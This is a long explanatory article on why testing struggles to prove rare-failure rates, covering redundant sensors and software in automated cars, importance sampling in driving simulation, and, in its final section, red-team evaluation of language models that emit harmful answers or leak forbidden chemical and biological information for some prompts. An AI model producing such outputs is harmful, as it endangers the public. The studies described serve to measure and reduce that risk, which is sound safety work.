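By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 failure-free hours to show at 95% confidence that one channel fails at most once in 10,000 hours. A hundred cars can do this in 300 hours each, testing both channels on the same drives. Showing directly that the complete system fails at most once in 100 million hours would take 300 million failure-free hours.

This multiplication depends on an unstated assumption about how long a failure lasts. Two failures in the same hour do harm only if they overlap. They overlap about once in 100 million hours, as Weast calculated, if each lasts half an hour, and about once in 180 billion hours if each lasts a second. But mud on a lens or a damaged radar could go unnoticed for ten hours, and failures that long would overlap about once in 5 million hours, which is too often for Weast's target.

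Independence matters far more. Suppose that 1% of the camera channel's failures also affect the other channel. The probability that both fail is then at least:

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The system is about 100 times worse than calculated, although each channel alone would still pass the same test.

This can happen even if the channels share no fault. Suppose very heavy rain falls in 1% of hours, and each channel fails in 1% of those hours and at no other time. Each channel still fails in one hour out of 10,000 overall. Even if their failures during the rain are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all hours, which is again one in a million. Hollander's two cars on the sunny hill had the same problem.

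### Why testing cannot confirm independence

A developer might try to measure the share of common failures. To meet Weast's target of one failure in 10 million hours, at most 0.1% of one channel's failures may affect the other. By the rule of three, the developer has to observe 3,000 failures of the first channel without the second failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours. Testing the complete system directly against the same target takes just as long, so checking the assumption uses up all the test time that the assumption saved.

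Butler and Finelli (1991) made this objection about aircraft software long before automated cars, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Engineers hoped to protect aircraft from programming errors by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system then fails about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

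They also showed that a long test can wrongly suggest that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together roughly once in several billion hours, but a common weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no common failure, so the engineers would conclude that the versions are independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. An experiment can refute independence if common failures are frequent enough to observe, but it can never confirm it at the level a life-critical system needs.

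John Knight and Nancy Leveson carried out the most famous experiment of this kind in 1986. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, so two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment's credibility was debated, but that other researchers confirmed its conclusion.

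Littlewood gives two reasons for the result: programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the teams never communicate, just as the two sensor channels fail together more often because of the rain. The experiments consistently show that several versions are more reliable than one, but they cannot show how large the improvement is in a particular system.

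Independence is more plausible for Mobileye's channels than for 27 programs written for the same task. Mud on a camera lens does not affect a radar, and Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults in well-separated hardware. But both channels need software to interpret their data. If developers train both on recordings from the same roads, both may fail on an object missing from those recordings. An error in a map that both channels use would also affect both.

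### Voting and simple backups

With two channels, the car also needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both. Weast considers this uncomfortable but harmless as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, which many do not.

A common compromise is to use three sensors and brake if at least two of them report an obstacle. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper calls the attempt to prove a finished car safe by test driving alone the "Approval Trap". In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. With uniform priors, the estimated probabilities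 of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, so the car fails to brake, is about 1.1 in 100,000. A tester who treated the car as a closed box would need about 100,000 successful stops to get the same estimate.

Werling and colleagues state that they assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate study of dependent failures. The example needs such a study because even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, this would show at 95% confidence only that such double misses occur in at most 0.3% of encounters. That limit is about 270 times the calculated rate, and only the independence assumption supports the lower figure.

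Littlewood described a design that needs a more plausible assumption. A complex main system has a backup so simple that engineers can hope to prove it free of faults. At Sizewell B, the main system had 100,000 lines of code and the backup was hard-wired. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and experts put the chance that the backup contains any fault at all at 1%. Littlewood made the cautious assumption that a faulty backup would fail every time the main system did. The probability that both fail is then:

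1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This requires only that the main system's failure probability does not depend on whether the backup has a fault. The two need not fail independently from one demand to the next, an assumption the experiments had refuted for programs. Testers can show the first number at 95% confidence with about 30,000 failure-free demands. But the 1% is a belief about a single design, so the calculation again needs evidence for a prior.

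Car designers are now trying similar arrangements. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle that normally perceives its surroundings with several machine-learning models and can switch to a separate path without machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a verified safety layer protects a vehicle against failures of a machine-learning layer. The proof assumes that the safety layer never makes an error within the conditions for which engineers verified it. It also covers only the functions that this layer monitors, which excludes failures in independent functions such as lane detection. A backup that has to find a pedestrian in the dark is harder to make simple, and so harder to prove correct, than a hard-wired circuit that shuts down a reactor.

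### Multiplying obstacles by misses

Engineers can also divide the risk into factors and measure each one separately. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this without assuming that errors are independent. It uses an imaginary car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and has to brake for stationary objects. The average number of collisions per kilometre is the number of objects per kilometre multiplied by the probability that the car fails to stop for one.

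As the car approaches an object, its sensors estimate the distance several times while there is still room to brake. The car hits the object only if every estimate is too long. If each is wrong with probability 1/1,000 and the errors are independent, three estimates would reduce the risk to one in a billion. But successive images of the same object are very similar, so an error in one may well recur in the next. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which all the estimates are wrong together, so having more than one doesn't lower the calculated risk. When they want to prove that a car is unsafe, they instead assume independence, which favours the car.

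The target is fewer than one collision per million kilometres. The approach is to show that there is less than one object per 1,000 kilometres and that the sensors miss fewer than one object in 1,000. If the true values are half of these limits, 15,922 sensor samples and about 26,500 kilometres of observed road give each claim an 80% chance of success. The permitted errors of 8% and 2% add up to 10%, so the combined result has 90% confidence. A direct test at the same confidence would take 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. Both claims have to succeed, which lowers the power to 64% if the two data sets are independent.

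Much of this evidence can remain valid after a change that would make a car's total mileage obsolete. After a software update, the developer has to repeat the sensor tests but not the count of objects on the road. In a new region, the developer has to count the objects again but can still use the sensor results if the objects and the weather are similar. The sensor samples must represent the objects the car will meet. If the samples come mostly from daylight and the objects lie on the road mostly at night, multiplying the two numbers gives too low a result.

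Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not claim that their example is realistic, since it assumes that the brakes always work, nothing else on the road moves, and braking for no reason does no harm. An analysis of a real car would have to include many more factors, including the chance that another car hits it from behind when it brakes without cause. They expect serious failures to come mainly from rare combinations of circumstances, some of which engineers can predict if they understand how the system works. They concede that for a closed box, "brute force testing" might be the only way to prepare for such a combination.

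## Simulation and deliberately provoked failures

Brute-force testing is more feasible in a simulator. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a developer can run thousands of simulated cars at once and test every new software version over the same miles before it reaches the road. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) described a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, with cars averaging 25 miles per hour, 1,000 processors would cover the 275 million miles of RAND's zero-death test in about 15 days.

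But simulation does not reduce the number of trials. Plain random simulation, which engineers call Monte Carlo simulation, draws each scenario as often as it occurs in real traffic. A scenario here means the road, the weather, the starting positions and what the other road users do. After about 100 failures, the standard error of the estimated failure probability p, its typical distance from the true value, is 10% of p. Seeing 100 failures takes 100/p runs on average. (A margin of 10% at 95% confidence is stricter and takes 384 failures.)

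If the car crashes in one run out of a million, the tester therefore needs 100 million runs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 simulated runs of a commercial self-driving truck took about 26 hours on a type of machine that rents for $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million.

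### Drawing dangerous scenarios on purpose

Nearly all of those runs would be uneventful. With *importance sampling*, the tester makes dangerous scenarios more common and then corrects the results for that change. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that studies of automated driving commonly use this method.

Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The failure probability is the average of c(x) over real traffic:

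p = Σ P(x) c(x)

The tester now chooses another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) does not change the sum:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

This is an average over scenarios drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n scenarios from q, run them, add up the weights P(x)/q(x) of the runs that end in a crash, and divide by n. If q makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it is in real traffic, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The method is valid only if q gives some probability to every scenario in which the car could crash.

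Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply in one run out of 100,000, and the car crashes in 10% of these runs and in no others. The failure probability is then one in a million. The tester makes the cut-in happen in 90% of the runs and leaves ordinary traffic in the other 10%. Each crash has a weight of (1/100,000)/0.9, or 1/90,000. A test of 1,000 runs contains about 900 cut-ins and 90 crashes, so the estimate is:

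90 × (1/90,000)/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The number of crashes typically varies by about nine from one such test to the next, so the standard error is again 10%. These 1,000 runs give the same precision as 100 million plain ones and would take about 13 hours on the machine that ran the truck simulations.

O'Kelly and colleagues point out that a perfect q exists in theory. It contains only scenarios that end in a crash, in their real proportions. Every weight then equals p, so a single run gives p exactly. But the tester would need to know p to calculate the weights, so in practice testers can only approximate this distribution.

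### A kind of crash that nobody looked for

Suppose the car has a second weakness. In one run out of 10,000, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans, and the car hits the pedestrian in 3% of these runs. This adds three crashes per million runs, so the true failure probability is four in a million. The tester doesn't know about this weakness and uses the same q as before.

Only about 100 of the 1,000 runs now contain ordinary traffic, and the chance that any of them ends with the car hitting a pedestrian is 0.03%. The tester will almost certainly see only cut-in crashes and report a failure probability of about one in a million, with a standard error of 10%. The true value is four times as high. The standard error does not reflect the missed pedestrian crashes, because the tester calculates it from the crashes that occurred.

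Importance sampling is still unbiased here, so the average over many tests is correct. In about one test out of 3,300, the car hits a pedestrian in ordinary traffic. That crash has a weight of 10, because ordinary traffic is a tenth as common in the test as in reality, and raises the estimate from one in a million to about 1%. These rare, large overestimates balance the underestimates. A correct average doesn't help a tester who runs the test only once. If q left out ordinary traffic altogether, every test would give too low an estimate.

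Importance sampling saves trials only for dangers that the tester or a search program can already provoke. For other kinds of crash, the tester can report a limit based on the ordinary runs. By the rule of three, 100 ordinary runs without a crash show at 95% confidence only that these other crashes occur in at most 3% of runs. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million ordinary runs without a crash.

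### How programs find the dangerous scenarios

O'Kelly and colleagues used a search program to find a good q. They simulated six vehicles on a stretch of Californian motorway, with human drivers modelled on recordings of real traffic. The program started with ordinary traffic and ranked the runs by how close, in seconds, the test car came to a collision. It then shifted q towards the most dangerous runs and repeated the process. By the end, the simulated traffic tended to box the test car in, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster than normal.

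This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, a small gain compared with the factor of 100,000 in the example. In one experiment, finding q took more runs than it saved. The program used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) to find q, then 100,000 for the estimate. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given an estimate about twice as precise for the rarest events, which occurred about 12 times in a million runs. For a car that steered by camera, the search took only 20,000 runs and was worthwhile.

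Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, made a fairer comparison by giving plain sampling the same total number of runs as their method, including those it used for searching. Their method calculates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of several stages, each large enough to estimate easily. A probability of one in 10,000, for example, is the product of four probabilities of one in ten. The program makes some ordinary runs and keeps those in which the car came closest to a collision. It varies these slightly at random, keeps the closest again, and continues until the remaining runs are failures. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. They then trained a second program on the failures to generate more of them.

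Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in simulation after it had already driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. In about one ten-second run out of 10,000, it crashed or came within a tenth of a second of crashing. At the simulated speeds, this is one failure in 1,250 miles. The staged search needed about a hundredth of the runs that plain sampling would have needed for the same precision, but plain sampling did better for events more common than one in 1,000.

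In 2023 Shuo Feng and others at the University of Michigan trained the simulated traffic around a test car to be dangerous. Driving recordings contain long stretches of predictable behaviour, from which a learning program learns almost nothing. According to Mcity, the university's centre for testing automated vehicles, the team removed these stretches and trained the simulated drivers only on moments that demanded action, such as another car running a red light. The team called this *dense reinforcement learning*. They tried it with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and found that it sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

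### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Michigan group, led by Henry Liu, who also criticised Waymo's safety comparisons, has since turned this work into a test that outsiders could apply to any company's car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. At every time step, a program identifies the nearby vehicle that could most easily cause a crash and makes dangerous manoeuvres by that vehicle more likely, while all the others drive normally. Each step has a ratio of real to altered probability, and the product of these ratios is the weight of the whole run.

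The program identifies dangerous manoeuvres using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It will therefore tend to miss situations that are easy for people but hard for the car, much as the tester in the example overlooked the pedestrians. Liu and colleagues include a setting meant to reduce the effect of such errors, but the test remains weakest for failures that no human driver would have.

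Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier evaluation with the group's simulator, had estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio fell more because the human benchmark rose, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, than because Autoware's estimated rate fell.

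Autoware crashes about once every 332 miles, so plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, and a tester hardly needs importance sampling. The study shows that the method can handle a complete driving system in city traffic, but not yet that it can measure the crash rate of a car that is as safe as a human driver. Plain simulation of such a car would take 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes.

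Warner and colleagues tested a more reliable system, commercial truck software. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's sensor readings of that vehicle's position. A simple driver model often used in research crashed in 40.1% of plain random runs. The commercial software had no crashes in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts its crash probability in this scenario below 0.15% at 95% confidence.

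Warner and colleagues then tried two search methods. The first, adaptive stress testing, rewards a learning program for using sensor errors to cause a collision, with the errors being as likely as possible. After training, it made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. The second repeatedly retrains a generator of sensor errors on the 30% of runs in which the truck came closest to the other vehicle. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of these, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. They attributed the other five to the planning software.

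The method that found fewer crashes is more useful for judging risk. Stress testing kept finding variations of a single pattern of sensor errors, which was so unlikely that the weights of those crashes would be practically zero beside those from the second method. A tester who used only stress testing would repeat the mistake with the pedestrians. Warner and colleagues do not use either method to calculate a crash rate for the road. They also set the sensor errors at the largest size a specification would allow, so even a correctly weighted result would describe an assumed worst case rather than a real truck.

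### Finding faults and measuring their frequency

A crash in 94.6% of runs is useful to an engineer looking for faults. In his 2016 Foretellix post, Hollander called the mixes of scenarios that serve this purpose "bug-finding distributions", as opposed to the expected distributions of real traffic. He knew of no automatic way to convert a fault's frequency under one into its frequency under the other. He called it "hopelessly naïve" to simply divide the failure rate by ten when a test contains ten times as many sharp turns as real driving.

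Suppose a car takes a sharp turn at 1% of junctions in real driving and at 10% in the test, and a fault appears only after two sharp turns in a row. Two in a row are 100 times as common in the test, so dividing the test's fault rate by ten makes the fault look ten times as frequent as it really is. If the fault has nothing to do with turning, it is equally common in both, and dividing by ten makes it look a tenth as frequent as it really is.

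Importance sampling avoids both errors because it weights each run as a whole, so a run with two sharp turns gets a factor of 1/10 for each. But this requires knowing the probability of the complete scenario under both distributions. Engineers testing Hollander's router can count how often the conditions for its rare bug occur in test traffic, but they can calculate a weight only if they also know how often those conditions occur in real networks.

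Hollander still advised developers to spend most of their simulation on rare situations. Foretellix's *Don't stay in Monte Carlo (for AV verification)* argues that a new car should first learn to handle the ordinary 95% of driving. After that, most of its remaining faults will probably be in the other 5%, which contains a huge variety of little-tested situations, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark highway. Foretellix develops testing tools and has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound for finding faults. Simulating mostly rare situations doesn't, however, provide the frequencies that a safety claim needs.

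Regulators and developers may want different tests for this reason. Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017) recounts a conversation with Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center, who had proposed simulating cut-ins with realistic speeds and distances. Hungar explained that regulators want to know the risk from problems they already suspect, such as a weak camera or slow brakes, and leave it to manufacturers to find the rest. Hollander's example of an unsuspected fault was a car that fails to stop for a cyclist only in the first few seconds after the driver switches on automated driving. Importance sampling suits suspected problems because testers know roughly what to vary. They would find the cyclist fault this way only if the simulated scenarios included the moment of switching over.

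Liu and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate in random traffic and separately tested 14 basic skills in prepared cases, with more cases from the dangerous end of the range. They ran each case three times and failed the car if it ever collided. Autoware passed six of the 14. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of cases. That figure depends on which cases the testers chose, and Liu and colleagues state that this part of the assessment does not estimate a crash rate.

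The random traffic also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault the group had not been looking for. Autoware's developers fixed it after the group reported it.

Tests that concentrate on difficult scenarios are not always better at finding faults. *Scenario-based testing*, in which engineers choose traffic situations instead of accumulating miles, is now common in the industry. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues called for a statistical foundation for it. They asked when a developer may stop testing, how much risk then remains, whether such testing makes a car safer than the same effort spent on random driving would, and how simulator errors affect the result.

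Spreading test runs evenly across scenario types can be more or less likely to find a fault than drawing them at random from real driving, depending on where the fault is. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, and the car has one fault, which appears in 1% of the runs of one type. A tester who spreads 1,000 runs evenly makes ten runs of each type and has a 9.6% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 runs drawn from real driving have only a 1% chance of finding it. If it makes up 20%, they have an 86% chance. Random driving tends to reveal the faults that cause trouble most often on the road, so repairing the faults it finds does more for safety.

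To estimate the remaining risk, Zhao and colleagues propose weighting each scenario type's failure probability by its share of real driving, as Popov did with driving conditions. This would turn scenario test results into a failure probability for ordinary use, but it requires the real share of every type and a simulator in which the car fails as often as it would on the road, and the tests supply neither.

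### Crashes that the simulator cannot produce

The *TeraSim* evaluation fed Autoware the exact position of every surrounding object and the state of every traffic light, so none of its runs could include a crash caused by a misread camera image. It made about 6,000 runs, which took 936 hours on several large cloud computers. If such errors cause half of a car's crashes on the road, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate, and further runs will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

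Leaving a component out of a simulation can also make a car look worse than it is. Most cars with OpenPilot have a radar, but open-source simulators had no radar model in 2019. Norden and colleagues therefore tested OpenPilot without radar, and warned that a car with one might have avoided some of the crashes. They also left out OpenPilot's check that the driver is paying attention.

Norden and colleagues could find OpenPilot's problems with weather because their simulator included sun and rain. In one simulated crash, low sun blinded the camera. The image recogniser's output correctly showed high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of this warning and accelerated into that car. Neither part failed badly when judged on its own, so separate tests of each might have missed the problem. A simulator without glare would also have missed it.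 They concluded that no search method can correct for unrealistic images or models of human behaviour.

Human behaviour is hard to model because real drivers rarely make dangerous mistakes while researchers are recording them. Liu and colleagues create mistakes by letting each simulated driver occasionally and temporarily ignore one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjust how often this happens until the different types of crash occur about as often as in police records. The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

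The close match is weak evidence that the simulator is right in other respects, because the group had adjusted the simulator to produce it. The match also concerns crashes between human drivers, which are common enough to provide good statistics. Nobody has such statistics for the mistakes of a new automated car.

Zhao and colleagues suggest directly comparing the failure probabilities estimated from simulation and from road tests. The difference between them comes from chance in the simulated runs, chance in the road tests, and the simulator's error. More simulated runs and road tests reduce the first two but not the third.

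In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by at most two percentage points. The calculated confidence is only 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs just meets the requirement. The developer then makes 50,000 runs with it and estimates the near-miss rate at between 2.69% and 2.98%.

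That narrow range describes the car in the simulator. Since the test allowed a difference of two percentage points, the rate on the road could still be anywhere from less than 1% to almost 5%. Zhao and colleagues stress that the developer needs separate evidence that the simulator is accurate beyond the 500 scenarios.

The comparison fails for serious crashes. A sample of 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator in which the car can never crash would match it. Confirming from road data alone that a simulated rate of one death per 100 million miles is right to within 20% would take about 9.6 billion real miles, the same distance needed to measure the rate without a simulator. For such rare events, trust in a simulator must rest mainly on evidence about its parts, such as whether its models of tyres, brakes and cameras agree with measurements. Zhao and colleagues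 propose combining this evidence with test results in a Bayesian argument, but leave that for future work.

### From one scenario to a fatality rate

QuantiVA is a verification method that researchers tested in the CARLA simulator. It can guarantee, for example, with 99.9% confidence that a driving system avoids a collision in at least 99% of runs of an emergency-braking scenario. The method trains a small neural network to predict the smallest gap between the car and other road users for any combination of speeds, distances and weather. It then measures how far the predictions are from the results of sampled runs, and tries to prove that the gap stays above 20 centimetres even after subtracting this error. If the proof fails, it divides the combinations into smaller groups and tries again, which shows engineers the conditions in which the car is least safe.

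The numbers in the guarantee are modest, since 688 runs without a collision would support the same statement. The 99% also refers to the distribution from which the tester draws the combinations, which may not match real traffic.

Even if it did match, the guarantee would be far too weak to establish a fatality rate. Suppose a car meets this emergency-braking scenario once every 1,000 miles. If it collided in 1% of these cases, it would have 1,000 collisions per 100 million miles from this scenario alone. Over the same distance, human drivers have about 190 reported crashes of all kinds, and 1.1 people die. To keep collisions in this scenario to 1.1 per 100 million miles, the car could collide in at most 1.1 of every 100,000 runs. Showing this at the same 99.9% confidence would take about 630,000 runs without a collision and would cover only one of the many scenarios a car meets.

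## Language models: cheap trials and the same statistical limit

A language model is a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a request, called the *prompt*. Its testers can run the real system as often as they like, while car testers have to choose between real miles, which are slow and dangerous, and simulated miles, which may not match the road. One answer costs a fraction of a cent, takes seconds and harms nobody unless someone acts on it, so a developer can afford a million trials before every release. If a test of that size still cannot rule out a risk, the reason is statistical rather than a shortage of cars or time.

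### One prompt, many answers

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*). An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Each prompt therefore has its own output distribution, which covers every answer the model could give.

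Nobody can list that distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows 2.3 billion different two-token answers. For answers of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, there are 48,262¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁴⁶⁸. By comparison, ten dice have only 60 million combinations. Nearly all of the 100-token answers are gibberish with practically no probability, but the sensible ones are still far too many to count.

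Testers of a language model can compute the exact probability of any particular answer without sampling, an advantage that testers of cars lack. This is of limited help because the same harmful instructions can take countless forms, and the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all those forms.

Testing only one answer per prompt can miss this risk completely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 random answers. Another program judged which answers were harmful.

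| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from false alarms by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge is fallible. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for that model's answers.

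### What a million clean answers can support

Suppose a developer draws a million prompts from real use, samples one answer to each, and finds none harmful. By the rule of three, the probability of a harmful answer is at most about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers daily. A billion is a modest figure, since OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and Angell and colleagues put language model use at billions of queries a day.

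For a model that gives a billion answers a day, showing that at most one a day is harmful takes three billion test answers with no harmful ones. In general, a zero-failure test needs three times as many trials as the system will perform in a given period to support a claim of at most one failure in that period. The price of a trial affects whether the developer can afford the test, but not how many trials it needs.

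The developer of a language model can often run that many trials. At a tenth of a cent per answer, three billion answers cost $3 million. Dorman and colleagues cite a Google figure of about 10¹⁵ tokens a month for its Gemini models, or nearly 400 million a second. At that speed, three billion answers of 100 tokens each would take about 13 minutes. But someone also has to judge the answers. A program that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would leave people with 300,000 false alarms to read. For a harm that must not happen even once in ten years, the test would need 11 trillion answers without that harm.

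### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A prompt can provide more information than one good or bad answer because it has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurably above zero even if no harmful answer has appeared. Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain more dangerous ones.

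For each prompt, Jones and colleagues convert the elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 should reach, even if the test contained only 1,000 prompts.

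If p is written as a power of ten, a straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻⁴·⁵, and one in 100,000 should reach about 10⁻³·⁴, or one harmful answer in 2,400.

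In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out forbidden information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Sampling answers to so many prompts would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues instead calculated each prompt's probability of producing one fixed sentence that contained the information. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, each before and after safety training.

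The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and underestimates are the more dangerous error here. But the straight line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

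Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to practice. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term from the forbidden instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether more than half of the answers to the worst prompt would be harmful.

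These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and Jones and colleagues point out that a developer could have tested that many directly. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line a million times further. In the example above, the worst prompt in a billion would then have an elicitation probability of about 9%. If the factor were 0.85 instead of 0.75, a difference that would be easy to miss with ten noisy points, the probability would be 0.5%.

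A more serious problem arises if the test contains no prompts of some rare kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. If one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that breaks the model, ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred of them. A test of a million will probably contain none, so a line fitted to its results will give no information about them.

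Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large "deployment", and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A version without the safeguard against riskier behaviour also improved the forecast, but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

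### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, set the narrower task of estimating how often a language model outputs a particular token that it almost never chooses. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so only the input is random. It is a string of tokens drawn from a fixed distribution, such as "English words" or "Python code". They picked output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero. To find the true values, they ran the models 4.3 billion times on each kind of input.

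Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One makes tokens that push the model towards the target more common at each position in the input. The other changes an input one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The remaining two methods record the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolate, without searching for inputs that produce the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Like the calculation for two sensor channels, it treats the parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent.

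The two forms of importance sampling did best, the recombination method came third, and the bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. Of the two, the position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton still want methods that do not depend on a search, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to calculate. For example, a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash could produce a given output from some input that nobody can find.

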